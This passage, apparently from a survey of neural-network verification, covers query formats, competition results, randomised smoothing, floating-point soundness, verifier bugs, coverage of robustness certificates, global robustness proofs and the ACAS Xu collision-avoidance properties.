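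Users worked around the limit by altering the network. They could merge two copies into one larger network and state the property for the merged network. For the taxiing aircraft, the designers added connections that carry the inputs through to the output, so that a query could compare inputs with outputs. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that merging removes the information that the copies are identical, so the verifier cannot reuse one copy's bounds for the other. The verifier also checks a different file from the one that will be installed.

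Matthew Daggitt, one of the designers, announced version 2.0 on the *vnn-list* mailing list in December 2025. A query can now declare several networks, and can declare that one is equal to another, which amounts to a second run. The lender's requirement about debt becomes a search for values that satisfy

d′ ≥ d and f(i, d′, p) < f(i, d, p)

where the income i and the payment list p are the same in both runs. Invariance under a particular reordering of the payments fits as well. So does a comparison of two different networks, for example the requirement that a compressed version of the loan network never differs from the original by more than 0.01.

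The new version also permits networks with several separate inputs and outputs, conditions on hidden layers, and an explicit choice of number format. Previously, different tools accepted slightly different versions of the language. Roy and colleagues define the meaning of every query mathematically and have used Agda, a program for machine-checked proofs, to check that the definitions are consistent. These changes don't make the queries easier to answer. A query about two runs still involves twice as many units as a query about one, and a requirement over all applicants still needs a much larger box than a requirement about one applicant.

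In 2026, every main-track benchmark came in both the old and new formats, and four benchmarks in the second track came only in the new one. One of these four tested monotonicity in the collision-avoidance networks, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50 of its queries. Ladner and colleagues do not describe the property, so the counterexamples may reflect an unreasonable requirement rather than faulty networks. Another of the four benchmarks compared pairs of collision-avoidance networks. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of its 50 queries and refuted the other four.

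### Large networks, small regions

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. Its benchmark has 18 queries, each about a different photograph. Some allow only one pixel to change, while others allow small changes to every pixel. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 in 2026, which is an achievement for a network of that size, but the queries cover only a tiny sample of the network's behaviour.

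Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can be hard to verify even when they are small, because they contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU. The competition's two vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters each and label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. With 100 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of 200 robustness properties in 2025 and 123 in 2026. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 as proved in 2026, but a mistaken proof would be difficult to detect because the benchmark's designers had removed queries with known counterexamples.

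The boxes for image networks are small. For the vision transformers, each colour value may change by 1/255, which is one step on the scale that computers use to store brightness and too small a change for anyone to see. The box still contains more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ distinct digital images, because each of 3,072 values can fall by one step, stay the same or rise by one, so testing could not replace the proof. In the benchmark with a moving camera, the camera shifts by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. Proofs have covered the whole input space only for networks with a few inputs and a few thousand parameters, such as those in cersyve.

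Developers can make proofs easier by taking a network's bounds into account during training, but the network loses some accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way for a benchmark in 2026. The table gives results for three of them. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved robustness.

| Images | Largest change per value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
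|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

When the allowed changes were four times as large, the certified share of CIFAR-10 images fell by almost half, and ordinary accuracy fell as well. Across all six networks, the verifier did not finish within 1,000 seconds on 2,994 of 60,000 images. For one network with wider layers, it did not finish in time on 14% of images.

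Memory also limits the size of the networks that can be verified. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone, and the verifier must also store the coefficients of its linear bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread this load over two graphics processors. One of their methods nearly halved peak memory but loosened the bounds in deeper networks. The other left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on networks with wide layers. They found that during branch and bound, the adjustable slopes for individual units took up more memory than the weights. Adding processors to hold the weights will therefore not be enough to verify much larger networks.

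## Must a robustness certificate be a proof?

A verifier's proof is a deductive certificate that covers every input in a region with certainty. Proofs are often infeasible for large networks, so researchers also use statistical certificates, which rely on random samples and hold with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. The two kinds of certificate differ in more than certainty, because they often concern different objects. A proof may not hold for the network that people actually run.

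### Randomised smoothing

The best-known statistical certificates come from randomised smoothing, which builds a new classifier from an existing one. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible guarantee for smoothing with normally distributed noise.

Let f be any classifier, for example a large neural network. Add a random number to each entry of an input x, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and write η for the whole list of random numbers. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to the noisy input:

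g(x) = the label c with the largest P(f(x + η) = c)

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a large network, so the certification procedure estimates them:

1. Run f on a few noisy copies of x and note the commonest label.
2. Run f on n fresh noisy copies and count how many receive that label.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound p on the label's true probability that holds with the chosen confidence.
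4. If p is greater than one half, report the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, report no result.

Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. The certificate means that g gives the same label to every input whose straight-line distance from x is less than R.

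The formula comes from a worst case. Suppose f gives the label with probability p on noisy copies of x, and the input then moves a distance d. The noisy copies move with it, so f may give the label less often. The probability falls most if f gives the label on exactly one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. That boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, so after the move the probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

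Suppose f gives the same label to all 100,000 noisy copies. If that label's true probability is p, this happens with probability p¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which equals 0.001 when p is about 0.99993. At 99.9% confidence, the true probability is therefore at least 0.99993, and the radius R is about 3.8σ. If only 99,000 copies agree, the radius falls to about 2.3σ. Even if a million copies all agreed, it would rise only to 4.35σ, because no finite sample can show that the probability is exactly 1. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but f also has to recognise noisier inputs.

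### The certificate belongs to the smoothed classifier

Suppose the lender's network labels every applicant "low risk" except those whose income falls within one particular one-dollar band, whom it labels "high risk". The network clearly fails local robustness for an applicant who earns three dollars less than that.

If the lender adds noise with a standard deviation of 100 dollars to this applicant's income, only about 0.4% of the noisy copies land in the band. The procedure then reports a radius of about 260 dollars. This certificate is correct for g, because the band is too narrow to change g's output, but it would be false for f.

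The lender can rely on the certificate only if it uses g, which means running f on many noisy copies of each application and taking the most common label. Each decision then takes many times more computation, and there is a small chance that the label from the sample differs from g's true label.

Like the unlabelled formula for local robustness, the certificate covers stability, not correctness. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the procedure to measure attacks, defining an attack's strength as the radius within which the smoothed classifier keeps giving the same wrong label.

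### Sampling the region itself

A tester can also leave the network as it is, draw random inputs from the region and count the failures. If a fraction q of the region fails, n independent samples all pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives q ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 samples without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the region fails.

Passing random tests does not rule out rare failures. Suppose a network with ten inputs fails only when each input lies in a particular tenth of its range. The failures fill one ten-billionth of the box, and a million random samples have about one chance in 10,000 of finding any. In the competition's box of 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images around a single image, more than 10¹⁴⁵⁹ could still fail even if a million samples all passed. The share of inputs that fail also depends on how the tester draws them, and an attacker does not draw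 them at random.

Conformal methods give a related kind of guarantee. Suppose the lender draws 999 applicants at random from a box and the highest risk score is 0.42. One more applicant drawn the same way is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the chance of a score above 0.42 is at most one in 1,000. This calculation doesn't require knowing the network's structure. Kaulen and colleagues report that the verifier NNV includes a conformal method because it scales better to large networks and inputs, although its guarantees are only probabilistic.

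| Certificate | What it covers | Which object | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's proof | Every input in the region | Usually the network in exact arithmetic | Rounding, a different installed network, a software bug |
| Smoothing radius | Every input within R | The smoothed classifier | An unlucky sample, at a stated rate, or a bug |
| Sampled failure rate | All but a small share of the region | The program that the tester ran | An unlucky sample, or inputs drawn in another way |
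| Conformal bound | One more random input, with a stated probability | The program that the tester ran | Inputs drawn in another way |

### Rounding errors

A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the program that runs, because the program rounds numbers. Computers store most network values in a 32-bit format that keeps about seven significant decimal digits. In this format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0 instead of 1, because the first sum rounds back to 16,777,216. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs showing that two verifiers were unsound for this reason.

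Rounding has also complicated the annual verification competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke a query's limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another submitted a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues explain that in 2026 a counterexample's input had to satisfy the limits exactly. A tool still received full points if the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, but the organisers did not use that counterexample to penalise another tool's proof.

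Until recently, it was unclear how much rounding matters for ordinary networks. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and whose code has a machine-checked correctness proof. The certifier uses a number L that limits how fast the top label's lead over another label can change. If the lead at x is greater than L times the radius, the other label cannot overtake the top label anywhere in the region.

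On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search through nearby images found none. Murray then sabotaged the classifier of handwritten digits by adding a million to every unit in its last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The network's accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, Murray found a nearby image that the network labelled differently. The same sabotage produced 204 false certificates for pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and 370 for CIFAR-10.

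To fix this, Murray calculates how far rounding could move the outputs anywhere in the region, and requires the lead to exceed this amount as well. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. The table shows how much this requirement lowers certified accuracy at 32 bits, alongside results for GPUPoly, an existing verifier that also allows for rounding.

| Images | Murray, exact | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
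|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.4% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Clothing | 79.5% | 79.1% | 49.4% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 3.0% |

The tools certify regions of different shapes, so it is more useful to compare the two columns for each tool than to compare the tools with each other. GPUPoly's 32-bit figures overstate its performance because Murray counted only part of its rounding error. At 64 bits, neither tool lost anything. Most leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, still assume that the network runs in exact arithmetic.

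### The network that people install

Rounding also depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers. That order can change with the processor, the software library or the number of inputs processed together. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks built to detect such differences and change the labels they output. On a graphics processor, one of these networks classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly when it processed them in batches of ten, but 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

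Szász and colleagues tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers on their networks. All ten detected the flaw in the network just described, but they all missed a network whose labels differ between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and another that misbehaves when numbers are added in a rare order. The second miss is less alarming because the bad behaviour did not appear in any of the eight environments tested. Both attacks require control over the network's weights, and Murray's results suggest that normally trained networks are much safer. Still, a company that downloads a network from a stranger could have a valid proof about how it behaves in exact arithmetic, while the network behaves very differently when run.

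More ordinary differences arise when developers convert a trained network into the file format that a verifier reads. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists errors such as a different rule for padding the edges of an image, or a changed order of the data. A proof about the converted file is then correct but concerns the wrong computation. TorchLean defines the network once in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and uses that definition both to run the network and to check certificates about it. The proof does not cover the fast code for graphics processors.

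Another approach is to verify the network as a C program. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) recommends this because the usual exchange formats omit implementation details that affect rounding. According to Murray, the tools for it can so far handle only small networks. Testing the installed program on sampled inputs also avoids this omission, because every run includes the program's rounding and conversion errors.

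### Bugs in verifiers

A false proof is hard to notice if nobody knows the right answer. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 26 small networks with known faults. Training pushed each network to mislabel a few chosen inputs by a narrow margin, and to correctly label any other inputs that repeated attacks found. They kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that much stronger attacks could not find. Any verifier that "proves" robustness around one of these has a bug.

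Three of the four verifiers tested accepted false properties. α,β-CROWN, the usual competition winner, and NeuralSAT each accepted up to 10 of the 206. The 2023 version of Marabou accepted 29, though the 2024 version accepted none. PyRAT made no false claims, but it also found none of the counterexamples.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because they shared a library for calculating bounds. In one kind of layer, which averages small patches of an image, the library assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap. It silently produced wrong bounds when they did. The developers have since fixed this. Until then, a user who ran both tools as a cross-check could have received the same false answer twice.

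Marabou's faults had already appeared in the 2023 competition, where it reported every property in the vision-transformer benchmark as proved. The organisers later found those results unsound, which is a reason for caution about ACT's perfect score on the same benchmark in 2026.

The 2026 competition included 60 queries from a new version of SoundnessBench. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and gave one wrong answer, while NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers. Across the main track, α,β-CROWN had one penalised answer, NeuralSAT had 94, and the AI-written Vibecheck had none. These totals also include cases where a tool reported a counterexample but did not supply a valid one, so they overstate the number of false proofs.

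### Checking the proofs

Verifiers are too large and change too often for anyone to prove all their code correct. It is easier to have a verifier record the steps behind each result and check those steps with a small, separate program.

For the small network in the previous section, the proof split into two cases, y = x₁ + x₂ and y = 2x₂. The record contains this split and the multipliers for the lower limits on the inputs, which are 1 and 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. The checker confirms that the cases cover everything and that the multiplied limits contradict y < 0.5, which a counterexample would have to satisfy. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing the multipliers as exact fractions, so that users don't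 have to trust the verifier's rounding.

*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a new checker for the proofs that Marabou produces. The checker uses exact arithmetic. Desmartin and colleagues proved its central calculations correct by machine, but they have not yet proved the whole checker correct. On 90 queries about a navigating robot, Marabou needed about 0.92 seconds to find its proofs. Its original checker took 0.05 seconds per proof on average, and the new one took 106 seconds. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the slowdown to data structures they chose to make their own proofs easier.

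Proof checking is still uncommon in this field. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) distinguishes four types of mathematical evidence that verifiers construct, and some tools combine several, so one simple checker cannot handle them all. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) connects neural network verifiers to general theorem provers, but the theorem prover has to accept the verifier's answer without checking it. The competition's organisers describe compulsory proofs as a long-term goal.

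Checkers can have bugs too. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, reports unsound behaviour in three proof checkers and five solvers for general logic problems. One solver produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one it was given. In response, Philipp has AI agents write two separately verified checkers for most proof formats, which makes a false proof much less likely to be accepted. This would not have stopped the false certificates that Murray found, because the certifier that issued them was already verified and its reasoning about exact arithmetic was correct.

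### How much accuracy can either kind certify?

The best deductive results in the previous section were certified accuracies of 66% on CIFAR-10 and 28% on TinyImageNet, for changes of up to 2/255 and 1/255 per colour value. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, for changes within a straight-line distance of 0.5. No other certified defence was workable on ImageNet at the time. Deductive methods have since also been applied to larger networks, and Murray cites certificates of the lead-and-L type for networks with billions of parameters.

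These percentages do not form a ranking, because the images and regions differ. A distance of 0.5 lets a single colour value change by half its range, or all 150,528 values in an image change by about a third of 1/255. (Whether either region matches the changes that matter in practice is a separate problem.)

Smoothing's need for extra runs on every decision and the accuracy that f loses on noisy inputs are bigger weaknesses than its statistical nature. Someone who certifies 10,000 images at 99.9% confidence should expect up to ten false certificates. If that is too many, they can raise the confidence with little loss of radius. With 100,000 unanimous samples, going from 99.9% to 99.9999% reduces the radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. No comparable error rate is available for a verifier with unknown bugs.

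A robustness certificate therefore doesn't have to be a proof if the user can deploy the smoothed classifier and has enough compute to run it. But a low failure rate on random samples is a poor substitute for a proof or a smoothing certificate when an attacker can choose the input.

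## How much behaviour do robustness checks settle?

Each robustness certificate covers a small region around one chosen input. Certifying 10,000 test images therefore leaves open how the network will behave on images that users submit later, if those images fall outside the certified regions. How much behaviour the certificates settle depends on how one measures their coverage.

### Coverage by volume

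A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, each between 0 and 1. The set of all possible images is therefore a cube in 3,072 dimensions with sides of length 1 and a volume of 1. If every colour value may change by up to 8/255, the region around one image is a smaller cube with sides of 16/255. Ten thousand of these cubes fill at most

10,000 × (16/255)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻³⁶⁹⁰

of the space, or less if some overlap.

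Larger regions would still cover almost none of the input space. A cube can grow only until it reaches the nearest point where the label changes, even if there is room in other directions. *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, by Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, instead gives each input value its own interval. The resulting boxes are on average 5.1 times as wide as those of earlier methods. If all 10,000 cubes grew by that factor in every direction, they would still fill only about 10⁻¹⁵¹⁶ of the space.

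But volume is a poor measure for images. Nearly every point in the large cube is a picture of random static, and it doesn't matter how a classifier labels static. Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space, so certified regions could in principle contain most photographs anyone will ever take while filling almost none of the volume. Doubling the radius multiplies the volume by about 10⁹²⁵ but may not add a single photograph. Volume is more informative for a network with a few meaningful inputs, such as income and debt, because many combinations of their values describe a possible applicant.

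### Do new inputs fall inside the certified regions?

It makes more sense to count real inputs that the developers have not used. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) did this for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. The paper measured the distance between two images by the largest difference in any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that regions around the training images covered 0% of the test images.

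In one of their examples, the training image closest to a new handwritten 1 is 0.53 away from it. The network classifies an altered copy of that training image, only 0.2 away from the original, as an 8. Any verified cube around the training image must exclude the altered copy, so it is too small to contain the new 1. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, found that even the two closest MNIST test images are 0.33 apart, while most verified cubes have a much smaller radius.

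This is partly due to the distance measure. If a pen stroke moves sideways by one pixel, some pixels turn from black to white, so the distance is close to 1 even though the digit looks the same.

The certificates are still useful despite their zero coverage, because they support a statistical estimate. In the 2026 competition, one CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 66%. If the test images are a random sample, about 66% of future images from the same source will receive a correct label that a verifier can prove robust, give or take one percentage point for a sample of 10,000. This estimate applies to the images as a group, so someone still has to run the verifier on a particular new image to find out whether its label is robust.

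Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen speed up such runs by grouping images that the network processes in similar ways and verifying each group together, which was 2.3 times as fast on average as verifying the images one by one. They point out that developers would like to check all "relevant" regions but have to use a test set instead, because nobody has formally described which regions are relevant.

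### Specifications written in the network's own units

Geng and colleagues argue that specifying a digit in terms of pixels is as hard as programming the classifier by hand. They write the specification in terms of the network's hidden units instead. A ReLU unit is active for a given input if its output is positive, and inactive otherwise. For the digit 1, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on every training image labelled 1 and record which units are active.
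2. List the units that are active for at least 99% of these images and those that are active for at most 1%. Ignore the rest.
3. Ask a verifier to prove that every possible input that matches both lists receives the label 1.

The third step uses no reference image or radius and covers every input that matches the pattern. For a network with four layers of 256 units, the proof succeeded, and 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%) matched the pattern, compared with 0% for cubes. The digit 1 was the best case; the pattern for 8 matched only 71% of its test images. A looser pattern for 1, listing only units that behaved the same way for every training image, matched 99%, but the verifier found counterexamples to it.

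The results on CIFAR-10 were much weaker. Geng and colleagues had to combine patterns with cubes, and at a radius of 0.12 they ruled out one particular wrong label for three of seven images.

In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) enlarged the verified regions by removing units from the pattern one at a time, as long as the proof still succeeded. For the digits 0, 1 and 4, this cut the patterns from more than 700 units to about 500 and raised coverage of the test images from 70–75% to 97–99%. This process took more than 700 calls to the verifier per digit, but a version that removes units at random needed about 30 and covered about 93% of the images. The method doesn't yet extend to large networks. For VGG-19, an image classifier with 8,192 units in the layers they studied, they could estimate patterns but not verify them.

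The weakness of these specifications is that they are partly derived from the network they are meant to check. In the extreme case, a pattern could refer to the output and require the score for 1 to be the highest. It would cover every image that the network labels 1, and its proof would be trivial, but it would not describe what a 1 looks like. Patterns that include units close to the output have nearly the same problem. High coverage may therefore mean that the pattern captures what the digit looks like, or only that it reproduces the network's classification.

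People's judgement enters only through the training labels. If a network has learned to treat some 7s as 1s, those 7s probably activate the same units as real 1s, and the proof will confirm the mistake. The 2023 experiments include a test image labelled 7 that matches the verified pattern for 1. Geng and colleagues blame the label, because such images look ambiguous to people too. They may well be right, but the pattern can't show whether the label or the network is wrong.

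A pattern is more convincing as a way to detect unusual inputs. On VGG-19, the unverified patterns rejected every image the researchers had altered to fool the network. They would also have raised many false alarms, since a typical pattern matched only about 40% of the training images in its class.

### Requiring robustness everywhere

Another way to cover unseen inputs is to require robustness at every point. Only a network that gives every input the same label can fully meet this requirement, as the chain of loan applicants showed, so researchers have weakened it.

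One repair uses the network's confidence. Most classifiers convert their scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest of these is the confidence. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, require that

label(x) = label(y) whenever ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > κ

The label may then change at a decision boundary as long as the network's confidence is low there. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) weakens this further by requiring the labels to agree only if the network's confidence exceeds κ on both inputs. A small change to the input may then turn a high-confidence "dog" into a low-confidence "cat", which is acceptable if a person reviews all low-confidence answers.

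Suppose a network has one input x, labels x by its sign, and has confidence 1/(1 + e^(−|x|)). Its confidence exceeds 0.75 when x is above 1.10 or below −1.10. The 2024 requirement holds for ε up to 1.10, the distance from either confident region to the decision boundary at x = 0, while the 2026 requirement holds for ε up to 2.20, the distance between the two regions.

Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, formulate two other repairs. The first gives the network an extra output that means "not robust here". Two nearby inputs must share a label unless at least one of them receives this output, which amounts to abstaining. The second is a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the output can change:

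|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K‖x − y‖ for all x and y

This suits the lender, whose network returns a score. With a suitable K, a 100-dollar difference in income changes the score by at most 0.01.

All of these requirements have trivial solutions. A constant score satisfies the Lipschitz bound even with K = 0, and a network that always abstains satisfies the rule about the extra output. The confidence versions restrict only confident answers, so one can satisfy them by dividing all the final scores by a large enough number that no answer is confident. This doesn't change any label. A proof of global robustness is therefore informative only alongside the network's accuracy and the share of real inputs on which it gives a confident answer.

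### Proofs about pairs of inputs

A global requirement compares two runs of the network, so the 2024 method by Athavale and colleagues joins two copies of it and passes the result to the verifier Marabou. They tried the method on networks with up to 50 units, including one that classifies German credit applicants as good or bad risks. They found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved global robustness for thresholds above 0.75.

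This is close to the lender's problem, but the network was right only 71% of the time. About 70% of the applicants in that data set are good risks, so calling everybody a good risk would work almost as well. The proof covers every possible applicant, but it gives little reason to use the network.

A high confidence threshold can also exclude most of a network's behaviour from the check. Athavale and colleagues tested whether a defendant's ethnicity could change a network's prediction of reoffending. They found counterexamples at a threshold of 0.99 and obtained a proof only at 0.999, so the proof covers only defendants about whom the network is almost certain.

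Two separate copies also make the bounds loose. If a unit's value lies between 0 and 1 in each run, subtracting the ranges gives a difference anywhere from −1 to 1, even when the inputs are nearly identical. The tool TwoSafe, from the 2026 paper, tracks the difference itself from layer to layer. This works well because ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers. According to Athavale and colleagues, the earlier method handled networks with 15 ReLU units, while TwoSafe handles single layers of 500 units, six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. They tested it on networks including one that classifies particles at CERN and one that recognises human activity from wearable sensors.

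*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds branching. Its tool, SABRE, splits a query into cases according to which of the two runs gives a unit the larger input. Of 817 queries that limit how far one output may differ between two nearby inputs, RaVeN, an existing method without branching, proved 115. SABRE proved another 204, leaving 498 open.

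"Global" in these results means within a specified set of inputs. For the collision-avoidance networks, the queries cover the input ranges set by the original benchmark. For images, SABRE compares pairs of inputs within a cube of radius at most 12/256 around one starting image. The image proofs establish more than a local robustness proof does, since both inputs can vary, but they don't cover images outside the cube.

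### What certified networks can compute

Even if verifiers became much faster, a network could be easy to certify without computing the intended function. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves a theorem about interval bounds, the simplest verification method. For every continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and every tolerance δ, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on any box match the true range of f on that box to within δ.

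Older theorems had already shown that networks can approximate any continuous function. The new part concerns interval bounds, which can differ between networks that compute the same function. Baader and colleagues describe two networks that both compute 1 − x for inputs between 0 and 1. Interval bounds place the first network's outputs between 0 and 1.5 and the second's between 0 and 1, which is the exact range.

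The proof cuts f into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from small bumps. The interval bounds for a slice can never exceed its height, and only four slices can add to the error on any box, so thinner slices give tighter bounds.

The theorem applies to both good and bad functions. If the lender's ideal risk score is continuous, it has a version with tight interval bounds, but so does a continuous score that falls as debt rises.

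It also follows that certificates on separate regions place almost no limit on a network's behaviour between them. Suppose we have 10,000 labelled images whose cubes do not touch. We can define scores that give the correct label inside every cube and the label "frog" everywhere else, except in a thin zone around each cube where the scores change smoothly. These scores are continuous, so some ReLU network approximates them closely enough for interval bounds to prove the correct label throughout all 10,000 cubes. That network has 100% certified accuracy on those images but labels almost every other photograph a frog.

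The theorem shows only that such a network exists. It doesn't establish how large the network must be or whether training would find it. In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extended the result to many activation functions besides ReLU and showed that no efficient general method can construct these networks. A trained network is therefore unlikely to behave like the frog example, but the evidence for that is its accuracy on images not used in training, and no robustness certificate can replace that evidence.

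## What did proofs about an aircraft collision-avoidance network leave open?

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Before anyone trained a network for it, its designers had a table of the advice the system should give. The network therefore has a nearly complete reference, which is rare for a learned model.

### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories every second: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The advisory depends on seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

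The designers computed the table by dynamic programming. They assigned penalties to unwanted events such as unnecessary alerts and near-collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. They also assigned probabilities to the ways each aircraft might move in the next second. A computer then worked backwards from later situations to earlier ones, scoring every advisory in every situation.

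*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full table of scores took up hundreds of gigabytes. A thinned version, with 120 million grid points and five scores at each, still needs over 2 gigabytes, which is too much for certified aircraft computers. Between grid points, the system uses the scores at the nearest one.

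Julian and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the scores. The version most researchers study has 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLU units and takes the other five quantities as inputs. Together they take up less than 3 megabytes.

### Ten properties

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten properties for these networks and checked them with a new verifier. The networks select the advisory with the lowest score.

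| | Requirement | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved on 41, no answer on 4 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved on 1, false on 35 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: some turn | 42 | Proved on all |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly: some turn | 42 | Proved on all |
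| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |
| 9 | Intruder near after "weak right": strong left | 1 | Proved |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |

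The 41 proofs of property 1 took 110 hours in total. Verifiers have since become so much faster that the difficulty now is that the properties specify only part of what the network should do.

Property 3, for example, applies only if the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching almost head-on, and both aircraft are fast. Those conditions cover about one forty-millionth of the volume of a network's input space. Even then, the property allows a turn in either direction. A system that always advised a strong left turn, with "clear of conflict" as its second choice, would satisfy every property tested on 41 of the 45 networks.

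Julian and Kochenderfer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, later made a similar point in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), calling such properties "only sanity checks".

### Excusing a failed property

Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" not be the worst of the five options when the intruder is more than ten miles away and much slower. Katz and colleagues found that 35 networks violated this seemingly safe necessary condition, but judged the behaviour acceptable. They explained that the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, and they had tested the property only where that advisory was a turn.

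The table's design partly supports this excuse. To stop the system from ending an alert too early, the designers penalised "clear of conflict" after a turn advisory if the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other by flying straight on. A slow intruder far ahead of a fast aircraft can meet that condition, so the property may not account for an intended feature.

But the excuse explains only why "clear of conflict" might not be the best option, not why it should score worse than a turn in the opposite direction. Looking up the same situations in the table would be an obvious check, but Katz and colleagues give no such comparison. They handled property 8 better. The counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

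Researchers can reasonably revise a property after a network fails it, since a condition they proposed as necessary may turn out not to be. But the evidence for revising it has to come from outside the network, because if the network's own behavior were sufficient grounds, no property could ever expose a fault.

The revised requirement should also replace the old one. Kaulen and colleagues still applied the original property 2 to all 45 networks in the 2025 verification competition. That is harmless when testing the speed of verifiers, but a counterexample to the property does not necessarily show a fault in the network.

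### Do the networks agree with the table?

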